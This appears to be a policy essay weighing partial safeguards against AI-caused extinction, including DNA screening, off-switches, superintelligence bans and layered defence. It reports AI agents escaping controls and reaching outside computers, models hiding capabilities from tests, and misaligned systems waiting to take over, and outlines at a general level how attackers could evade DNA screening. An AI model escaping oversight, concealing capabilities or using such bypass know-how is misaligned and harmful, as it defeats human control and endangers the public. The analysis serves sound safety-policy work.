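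*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from attackers working alone. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual chance of such an attack causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. The paper equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or less than 0.02% of the world's population.

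The institute's forecasts therefore can't be read as forecasts of extinction. They also include accidents, because Parry and colleagues count a laboratory leak as human-caused. RAND, however, found extinction implausible unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it.

It is unclear whether screening would stop that actor as often as it would stop an ordinary terrorist. Someone trying to kill everyone might need several pathogens, and so might have to place more DNA orders that a company could catch. But that person would probably also have more skill, money and patience than a typical attacker. A state weapons programme could make its own DNA, and a new pathogen might not resemble anything in a screening database.

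For illustration, suppose that one in 10,000 of the epidemics in the institute's influenza scenario would end in extinction. If safeguards cut the annual chance of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, and stopped the most dangerous attackers as often as other attackers, they would lower extinction risk by 0.85 in a million each year. With eight billion people alive, that would save an expected 6,800 lives a year. If the safeguards were only a tenth as effective against the most dangerous attackers, they would save an expected 680.

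DNA screening's effect on extinction risk is tiny compared with the 10% risk that some experts attribute to AI, but it is not zero. RAND couldn't rule out that a pathogen might cause extinction, and nobody knows enough about the people who might use one to say that screening would never stop them.

### How an attacker could get around screening

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will require recipients of federal life-sciences research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up a sequence. They must also report suspicious orders, which matters because an attacker whose order is merely refused can try another company.

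The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New ones will have to refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, except during limited offline use. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomes these rules but points out that they don't apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals. An attacker could therefore avoid them by not taking federal money and finding a supplier that doesn't screen.

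*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, describes other gaps. Kevin Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that an attacker could order short DNA fragments from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall, of Johns Hopkins University, notes that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter existing DNA instead of synthesising new DNA.

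Screening software also needs regular updates. In October 2025, researchers showed in computer tests that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past it, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers didn't show that these proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies had released fixes before the study appeared, but the next person to find such a flaw might not tell them.

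Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set two targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If these figures were independent, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face about a 72% chance of detection, but one who knew which suppliers were careless could avoid detection. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want governments and companies not to reveal which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

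Laws could close some of these gaps. In the US Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 both address screening, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants lawmakers to merge them into one law covering every supplier. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening. AI companies lose little by supporting it, since the DNA industry would pay most of the cost.

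An American screening law would still not cover DNA suppliers abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's suppliers and recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their AI talks. Britain is considering its own law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that even without a treaty, foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. Suppliers with no American customers would not have that incentive.

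### Red lines for AI

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its organisers offered examples without committing the signatories to a particular list.

Some of the examples would ban people from giving AI control over nuclear launch, using it for mass surveillance or social scoring, or deploying autonomous weapons. These bans have the same strengths and weaknesses as the measures already discussed, though a worldwide agreement would leave fewer countries outside the rules.

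Other examples limit AI systems themselves. One would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and another would prohibit systems that people can't immediately shut down. These rules directly address takeover, because a misaligned system is much easier to stop if it can't copy itself to outside computers.

Whether such a rule is a partial safeguard depends on whether it limits what a system *does* or what it *can do*. A company could comply with a ban on unauthorised copying by guarding the model's weights and restricting its internet access. This would be a partial safeguard, since the model could remain just as capable. A ban on any system able to copy itself would probably rule out the best programming agents, because copying files, renting servers and installing software are ordinary programming tasks. That ban would limit general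 capability, so it would no longer count as a partial safeguard. Proposals to ban superintelligence go further in limiting general capability.

The weaker rule is easier to accept but harder to check, because inspectors could test a company's security and still miss an unauthorised copy leaving, just as OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had reached the internet. A rule against building a dangerous capability would apply before any escape, but developers would need reliable tests for that capability, and a model that could recognise a test might hide the capability.

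### What makes a narrow measure reach a route

Narrow measures work best when they guard a step that is scarce, visible and hard to replace. If only a few people or companies can provide something that an attacker or an AI needs, a rule for those few covers much of the route. If others can see the step happening, they have a chance to stop it. If the step has no good substitute, an attacker or AI blocked there can't easily switch to another route.

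A ban on manipulation by AI would be hard to enforce, because almost any chatbot can attempt it and much of it happens in private. A system that couldn't persuade someone might also hack or bribe its way to the same result. Few people or systems can order a nuclear launch, and that power is hard to replace, but other governments can't easily see what software an adversary has put in its command system.

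Controls on DNA synthesis work better because suppliers see each order before filling it. This advantage could shrink as benchtop synthesis machines improve and spread, since laboratories that make their own DNA don't have to order it. Rules for these machines are therefore most useful before many unrestricted ones are in use.

Limits on producing the potent gases in RAND's greenhouse-gas scenario may be the measure that best fits a route to extinction, although they have nothing to do with AI. Making enough of these gases would take enormous factories, which are hard to hide and could not be replaced by small laboratories.

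On the route to extinction through AI takeover, the step best suited to a ban is training a frontier model, because it takes large numbers of advanced chips in data centres that are hard to hide. But restricting training would limit how capable AI becomes, so it would not count as a partial safeguard. Partial safeguards against takeover therefore have to target later steps that are easier to hide, such as copying the model's weights or gaining access to other computers.

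## Do partial safeguards make stronger measures more or less likely?

Even if a partial safeguard never stops a dangerous system, it can change extinction risk by affecting whether governments later adopt something stronger. This indirect effect could outweigh the direct one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments halt frontier AI development, and that extinction risk is 2% with a halt and 10% without one. The total risk is then 9.2%. A safeguard that lowered the risk in the no-halt case from 10% to 9.9% would reduce the total to 9.11%. But if the safeguard also made politicians feel they had done enough, and the chance of a halt fell from 10% to about 8.9%, the total risk would return to 9.2%.

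### The international off-switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) set out the stronger measures that MIRI's governance researchers want. They compare four ways governments could respond to advanced AI and use their own judgement to rate the danger of each.

| Scenario | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
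| Off-switch and halt | Build the means to stop frontier AI worldwide, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The United States races to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Governments leave most decisions to AI companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rivals threaten to disrupt each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

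The international off-switch would give a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, the power and equipment to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments could first deal with any emergency, such as a model that had copied itself to outside computers. They could then agree on a pause of months or years and use that time to prepare a moratorium that could last decades. MIRI's *Summary* of the plan says narrow AI for medicine and biology could probably continue.

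Enforcement would depend mainly on the chips used to train frontier models, which are hard to hide in large numbers and which only a few companies can make. But better algorithms may let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips, and more countries may build their own chip factories. A monitoring system that would work today might therefore not work in ten years, which is a strong reason to start early.

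Too few governments currently want a halt, so Barnett and Scher ask them to "preserve the option to halt". They argue that a country can support having the ability to stop AI without agreeing that anyone should stop it now. They add that the monitoring needed for a halt would also help against terrorism. The necessary equipment and institutions could take years to build, and a disaster might come without warning.

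The means of halting AI are controversial even if, as MIRI says, it "seems uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology. Countries would have to let outsiders monitor their data centres, and a government that expected others to use an off-switch against it would have good reason to refuse. Even Kennedy's much weaker off-switch bill failed to get unanimous consent in the US Senate.

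According to MIRI, light regulation "does nothing" about loss of control, because companies would keep building systems nobody knows how to steer. Emergency measures are limited too, because shutting down one rogue system leaves every developer free to build the next. But Barnett and Scher also recommend researching light measures that could improve security, let officials see what companies are doing, or reduce racing between them. They see some of these as steps towards an off-switch.

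Monitoring could help prevent a race even before anyone agreed to a halt. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a simple model of two countries that could each race to build superintelligence. One country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither races. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because that lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If it expects its rival to hold back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country's best choice depends on what it believes the other will do, so a modest agreement that let each check on the other could keep both from racing.

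Carlsmith acknowledges that the model fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger. He supports "building the brakes" but worries that international restraint could concentrate power over AI or give an advantage to authoritarian states. A badly designed attempt could also provoke a backlash without making people safer.

### Bans on superintelligence

Some legislators want to ban superintelligence now. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States, and that a British bill has the same aim. The American bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that individuals who broke the law could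 go to prison for up to 20 years and that companies could be forced to dissolve. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The definition of superintelligence is the hardest part of a ban to write. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. By late September, the definition required a system to exceed human cognitive ability or be capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The change from "match" to "exceed" matters a great deal because existing models already match people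 at many tasks.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has traits the bill would ban, according to the bill's sponsors. The bill will have far more opponents if its definition covers current models. If it covers only much stronger ones, someone has to recognise the limit before a company crosses it, and a model might hide what it can do. Partial safeguards such as compulsory tests and incident reports could provide some of the evidence needed to recognise that limit.

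### Can weak rules lead to strong ones?

Dickens describes several ways weak rules could prepare for an international ban. A government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who can build advanced AI, so it needs a way to monitor developers or chips. Published safety tests and legal protection for whistleblowers make the public more likely to hear about frightening behaviour. A first law might also make a second one seem less radical to politicians.

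Only some partial safeguards offer these benefits. Incident reports and chip licences would give officials information or powers needed for a halt. Paper charts in hospitals and a ban on using AI to read employees' emotions would not. The AI Kill Switch Act would establish who can order an American company to stop a model, but it would do little to reveal who was training one abroad.

Dickens also describes two ways weak rules could make strong ones less likely. First, campaigners have limited time, and working on a weak bill leaves them less of it for a strong one. A group that only endorses a bill already before a legislature loses little time this way. Second, politicians may develop regulation fatigue and answer each new proposal by pointing to the rules they already have.

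Psychologists have tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one, known as the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About 17% agreed when asked outright, compared with 76% of those whom the researchers had earlier asked to display a tiny sign on the same subject. But when Beaman and colleagues (1983) combined the later experiments, the evidence was mixed, and some of it pointed in the opposite direction. Dickens cites this as the most rigorous relevant research he found, though he doesn't think it very rigorous. Findings about householders also may not apply well to legislatures, where members bargain with each other, hear from lobbyists and lose elections.

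Research on climate policy is closer to the question. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants supported a carbon tax less when the researchers also offered a "nudge" that enrolled households in green electricity by default. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of a cheap solution. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and participants still liked the nudge.

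If AI policy works the same way, campaigners could support an off-switch law without weakening the case for a ban, as long as they were honest that the law would do little against a system that had already escaped. That is a big assumption, because the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read about a policy, and so can't show what a parliament will do five years after passing a law.

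Thierer, who opposes the AI Kill Switch Act, warns that it could create a "false baseline of safety" by making people think they are safer than they are. The bill is open to this criticism because it doesn't require tests. Officials and customers might take greater risks because they trusted a switch that would fail in an emergency. Regular tests with published results would reduce this danger and give legislators a reason to act if the switches kept failing.

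People who worry about present harms have the opposite concern, that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophes made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that people can worry about both. The experiments didn't test whether passing laws against the immediate harms would make people less willing to support a halt.

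### Could safety measures make the first disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures could increase the danger from AI. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

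1. A serious safety failure will happen. Cappelen and his co-authors count an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

To see how the third premise could be true, suppose AI has a 50% chance of a serious failure each year, so the average wait for the first failure is two years. If safety measures cut the annual chance to 10%, the average wait becomes ten years. If AI keeps improving at the same rate, the system that fails will, on average, be eight years more advanced.

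Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing harm takes much more precision than causing it. They add that even if protection and danger grew at the same rate, danger would eventually get ahead for a while by chance, and even a short lapse would be catastrophic if the system were powerful enough.

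Mitigators reject the second premise and want to limit the damage when a failure comes, using measures such as off-switches and fallback systems. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that mitigation can keep up, since it has to work through the same fallible people and can't bring back the dead. But they allow an exception. Handles fixed to the rock might let the climber get higher, but she could also grab one as she fell. Handles could therefore be worth providing, and an off-switch that stops a failure partway through may be more like a handle than chalk.

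Holists say that looking only at the first failure is a mistake. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is clearly right, even though the first attack then kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but reply that with AI, the later attacks aren't certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

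This reply shows that the argument depends heavily on what people learn from disasters. If a small AI disaster would change nothing, preventing it saves lives without raising extinction risk, unless the apparent safety attracts investment and speeds up AI development, as the paper suggests it might. If a small disaster would lead governments to halt AI development, preventing it could raise extinction risk. A halt would also undermine the first premise, because a serious failure is no longer certain once governments stop building more powerful systems.

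The third premise doesn't hold for every safeguard either. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterile surgical instruments from their argument, since sterilising a scalpel doesn't make it more dangerous later. Screening DNA orders and banning small attack drones seem equally harmless, because neither helps anyone build a more powerful model. The argument applies more to off-switches and fallbacks, because they could make companies and their customers more willing to adopt powerful AI.

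### Would a warning shot come, and would people heed it?

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that alerts people to a larger danger. In a separate paper, Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that preventing accidents could remove the warning shots that would persuade people to ban dangerous research. They consider letting accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred find this argument appealing but raise serious objections.

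One objection to allowing accidents as warnings is moral, because a campaigner who lets people die causes certain harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. Another is that an accident may not work as a warning. It would have to be frightening enough to change policy but small enough to leave people in control. If an AI system killed a few people, companies could call it a technical fault that they had since fixed. If it nearly killed everyone, it might be too late to stop the technology.

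A misaligned system could also behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, in which case governments that waited for an accident would get no warning. This possibility weakens the case for allowing accidents more than the case for detecting them, because monitoring might catch a system while it was preparing. Campaigners who had tried to prevent an accident would also be more believable afterwards than those who had stood by.

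Sterri and Skjelbred would instead rely on anger about job losses, which companies can't easily dismiss as a fault. They suggest that campaigners might have to oppose policies that soften the effects of automation, so that workers feel enough pain to organise. They acknowledge that mass unemployment could also produce more skilled people willing to misuse AI, or an authoritarian backlash that made international agreement harder.

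Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, thinks there have been enough warnings and wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

### Two treaties that started small

In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had discussed a ban on all tests but couldn't agree on how many inspections a country should allow on its own territory, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground testing legal.

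The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had been the public's main complaint, but it didn't stop the arms race. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after 1963, nearly all of them underground, and the world's stockpile of warheads grew until the mid-1980s. Governments didn't finish negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1996, and that treaty has never entered into force.

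The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty seems to have weakened the demand for a stronger agreement. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer describes how American protest against nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963. One reason he gives is that the danger seemed to have receded, but another is the Vietnam War, which gave activists a more urgent cause. And without the partial ban there might have been no treaty at all, since the dispute over inspections had already blocked a full ban.

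Efforts to protect the ozone layer were ultimately more successful. In 1978, the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in most aerosol sprays. This resembled banning particular uses of AI, because companies could still make CFCs and sell them for refrigerators, foams and solvents. Growing demand for those uses offset much of the reduction from aerosols.

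In 1985, governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that committed them to research but not to any cuts in CFCs. The same year, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, governments strengthened this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries up to 1996.

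The Protocol shows that a weak agreement can grow into a strong one within a few years. But it had features that the test ban lacked. Governments had to review the limits regularly in light of new science, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. Few AI proposals have anything similar. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for yearly updates to its scope but includes no schedule for tightening the duties it would impose.

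We can't estimate how likely an AI halt is from these two histories, because two treaties are a tiny sample and historians remember them because they were important. We also can't know whether governments would have phased out CFCs just as quickly without the 1987 agreement, since the evidence of damage was getting stronger anyway. Barnett and Scher call the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention imperfect precedents, because countries gave up technologies with fairly modest short-term benefits. AI is likely to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, up to the point where progress would have to stop. Inspectors would also have more trouble with chips than with CFCs, because the same chips can do harmless work.

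The two cases do show that the kind of limit matters. The test ban and the aerosol ban each restricted one use of something but let people produce more of it for other purposes, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted production itself. The corresponding step in AI would be to move from restricting uses to limiting the training of frontier models, which no partial safeguard does.

### Did the incidents of July 2026 work as a warning shot?

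The attack on Hugging Face is a small test of whether warnings lead to stronger measures. If they do, proposals should have become more ambitious after July 2026, their sponsors should have cited the attack, and more legislators should have supported them.

According to MeriTalk, Sanders' office justified the ban on superintelligence partly by citing incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped controls or gained unauthorised access to outside computers. Ten House members from both parties also cited escaped agents in September, but they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills already before Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

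Proposals also became more ambitious, though less than the dates suggest. In May, Senator Josh Hawley had called his own bill on evaluating AI risks "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), and a ban on superintelligence goes much further. But some people already wanted drastic limits, and the incidents strengthened their argument. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) dates from 25 March, almost four months before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Krueger had called for an international ban in January.

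Other events could explain the later demands. In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that "superintelligence is arriving" after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. That demand followed a sign of growing AI capability rather than an accident. The Los Angeles Times reports that potential 2028 presidential candidates had been hurrying to publish AI plans.

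The public is worried about AI, but it isn't clear that what happened in July caused this. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Without an earlier result for the same question, the poll can't show whether concern changed after July. In the November elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, but some may have been thinking about electricity bills or noise.

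By early December, neither the ban nor the AI Kill Switch Act had become law. This may be because the warning was too small, and a larger one might have had more effect. Nobody died in the July attack, and Anthropic and Meta could attribute their own incidents to badly configured tests, much as Sterri and Skjelbred would predict. Congress also had a Republican majority, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will try again in January with a Senate majority behind him, but Trump could still veto the bill.

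## How large is the combined effect, and what evidence would change the estimate?

Coverage, effectiveness and bypass fit into a simple formula. For each route to extinction:

Risk removed = *p* × *c* × *e* × (1 − *s*)

Here *p* is the probability that AI causes human extinction by that route, *c* is coverage, *e* is effectiveness and *s* is bypass. The product *pc* is the part of the risk that passes through the step the safeguard protects. Multiplying by *e* keeps only the cases in which the safeguard works, and multiplying by 1 − *s* removes those in which extinction still happens another way.

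A safeguard can remove at most *p* × *c*, even if it works perfectly. If almost every blocked attempt succeeds by other means, the safeguard removes very little risk, even with excellent coverage and effectiveness.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction over some period. Takeover accounts for 6 percentage points of this, misuse for 2, war for 1 and gradual loss of influence for 1. All the figures in this example are invented to show how the formula works.

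| Safeguard | Route | *p* | *c* | *e* | 1 − *s* | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons ban | War | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Weapons ban | Takeover | 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Off-switch alone | Takeover | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Off-switch with fallback systems | Takeover | 6 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 1.08 |

In the first row, clashes between autonomous weapons start 40% of the wars that would end in extinction. The ban prevents half of those clashes, but a quarter of the wars they would have started break out anyway for other reasons. In the second row, only a tenth of the takeover risk depends on an AI system seizing autonomous weapons, and a system that can't get them nearly always finds another way to take over. The ban lowers the risk of extinction by 0.18 points in total.

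The off-switch covers half of the takeover risk, because the other half comes from systems that people can't reach in time. It works in 30% of the cases it covers. Fallback systems raise this to 45%, because officials who can shut a system down without much disruption will act on weaker warnings. Fallbacks have no separate row because in this example they help only by making the off-switch more effective.

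Together, the three safeguards reduce the risk by 1.26 points, leaving 8.74. The 1.26 figure slightly overstates the benefit because the ban and the off-switch would sometimes have stopped the same takeover, but correcting for this overlap lowers it by less than 0.01 points.

A reduction of 1.26 percentage points would remove about an eighth of the total risk. With eight billion people alive, it would save about 100 million lives in expectation, far more than most public policies do. Krueger and the MIRI researchers would still find the remaining risk intolerable.

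### Which figures matter most

The result depends heavily on the off-switch's coverage, *c*. If *c* falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the off-switch removes about 0.11 points instead of 1.08, and the three safeguards together leave 9.71 points of risk. Coverage could be that low if nearly all the takeover risk came from systems that hid their intentions until they had copies on computers nobody could find.

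Better engineering would not make up for low coverage. A perfect off-switch with no bypass would remove 3 points if its coverage were 0.5, but only 0.3 if its coverage were 0.05. Someone who thinks off-switches are nearly useless may therefore agree with a supporter about how well the equipment works, but disagree about whether people will still be able to stop the first dangerous system.

An analyst can easily count the same weakness twice. If an AI system could escape in ten minutes, the analyst could lower the estimate of coverage, because the off-switch doesn't apply to such a fast escape, or the estimate of effectiveness, because the switch would be used too late. Either adjustment is reasonable, but making both would understate the safeguard's value.

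Dividing the same total risk differently between routes can reverse the ranking of the safeguards. Suppose another person also puts total risk at 10%, but thinks war accounts for 4 points, misuse for 3, takeover for 2 and gradual loss for 1. With the same coverage, effectiveness and bypass, the weapons ban now removes 0.61 points and the off-switch with fallbacks removes 0.36. The two people would rank the safeguards differently because they disagree about whether war could kill everyone.

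In this example, none of the three safeguards reduces the risk from misuse, but screening DNA orders might. With coverage of 0.5, effectiveness of 0.4 and bypass of 0.5, it would remove 0.2 of the 2 points. These figures are deliberately less favourable than those in the biological-risk forecasts, because someone trying to kill everyone would probably be harder to stop than a typical attacker.

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, although a safeguard can change how people behave. Suppose a reliable off-switch made companies confident enough to release riskier systems, raising takeover risk before any shutdown from 6 points to 7. The switch would remove 18% of that and leave 5.74 points, so the net benefit would be 0.26 points instead of 1.08. If takeover risk rose to about 7.3 points, the benefit would disappear. A safeguard could also influence later policy, which might raise or lower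 the risk by even more.

The effectiveness of safeguards will also change over time. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, constrain and interrupt them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap doesn't prove control has failed, because existing safeguards may still have a comfortable margin. But an off-switch that worked 45% of the time against the systems of 2026 could work much less often against those of 2030.

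### The case for layers

Several safeguards that each remove a small share of the risk could together remove most of it. If ten safeguards each removed 10% of the risk left by the others, about 35% of the original risk would remain. Engineers call combining several protections "defence in depth". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) traces the approach to fields such as nuclear power and cybersecurity, where failures do serious damage, systems are complex and threats are uncertain. The protections should be independent and redundant, so that nobody relies on one of them alone.

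In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, applied this idea to threats ranging from asteroids to AI. They describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover. A threat has to get through all three to cause extinction:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(it becomes global) × P(it then causes extinction)

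If these probabilities are 20%, 50% and 1%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves the chance of extinction, so reducing the first from 20% to 10% lowers the risk as much as reducing the last from 1% to 0.5%, although the second change looks tiny. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend asking how many times we can halve each probability for a given amount of money.

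A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, for instance, people could do little to keep the damage local, so it makes more sense to deflect asteroids beforehand or to store food. Where each layer has a decent chance of working, the cheapest improvements to any one soon run out. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors conclude that a large enough budget should be split between all three layers.

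The value of layered defenses is a good argument for partial safeguards against misuse. Screening DNA orders could prevent a biological attack, quarantine could limit its spread, and isolated communities could survive it. Each layer involves different people and equipment, and an attacker who gets through one still has to get through the others.

The argument is weaker for takeover. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors distinguish threats that reach people by accident from "agency risks", in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody. Such an actor can anticipate and counter the survivors' plans. Their agency risks include an AI agent that kills humans to stop them from interfering. If an AI had already taken over, the chance of extinction might be close to 100% and very hard to halve, so prevention and response would have to provide nearly all the protection.

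Their example of AI takeover also involves "leverage", meaning that the damage grows enormously in very few steps. This leaves few opportunities to respond, but blocking even one step would be extremely valuable. They also warn against response plans that the disaster itself would disable, such as instructions for a power cut stored only on a computer. An off-switch that depends on software an AI could alter has the same flaw.

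Safeguards against lesser harms could also help keep the layers of defence intact. According to Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors, a regional war could weaken many defences by hindering international cooperation, even without becoming a global catastrophe. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights there that planes couldn't use the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off. In the worked example, if a weapons ban prevented a war and so lowered takeover risk from 6 points to 5.8, this indirect benefit of 0.2 points would exceed the ban's direct benefit of 0.18.

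Gruetzemacher makes a related case for resilience. He separates losses of control that would be extremely difficult to reverse from those that would be impossible to reverse, since a response plan can help only with the first kind. Like a fallback system in a hospital, secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity could make a country's leaders more willing to order a drastic shutdown in time.

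Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want AI policy to centre on resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they warn that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations could create single points of failure. But they expect AI to spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did, and they doubt the usual accounts of superintelligence. Someone who expects an AI takeover within days would find their argument much less reassuring.

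### When layers fail together

Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If the same cause always makes all three fail, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

Even a modest shared cause of failure makes it much more likely that all the safeguards fail together. Suppose each of three safeguards still fails 10% of the time, but in a fifth of those cases a common cause defeats all three. They fail together slightly more than 2% of the time, about twenty times the 0.1% rate for independent safeguards. Adding a fourth and fifth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the common cause would still defeat all of them 2% of the time.

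Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures were perfectly correlated, they would all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as a single technique with a 1% failure rate.

Dung and Mai examined seven methods of making AI systems safe, mostly through training and design, and seven conditions under which such methods might fail. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't be used to estimate how often real systems would fail.

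Two of the shared conditions also apply to partial safeguards. One is that developers may be unwilling to accept the cost of safety. A company under commercial pressure might skimp on training methods, delay shutdown drills and neglect its fallback systems, all for the same reason. The other is a sudden jump in capability, which could make several protections obsolete at once because engineers had tested them all on weaker systems.

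Partial safeguards can still help, because a safeguard that fails for different reasons than the others can be more valuable than a more reliable one that fails whenever they do. For example, a power cut doesn't depend on whether a training method worked, and a verified controller on a chemical tank doesn't depend on whether a company noticed that its model was deceiving people. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and governance controls, but they call such controls promising additions because these differ from the methods they studied.

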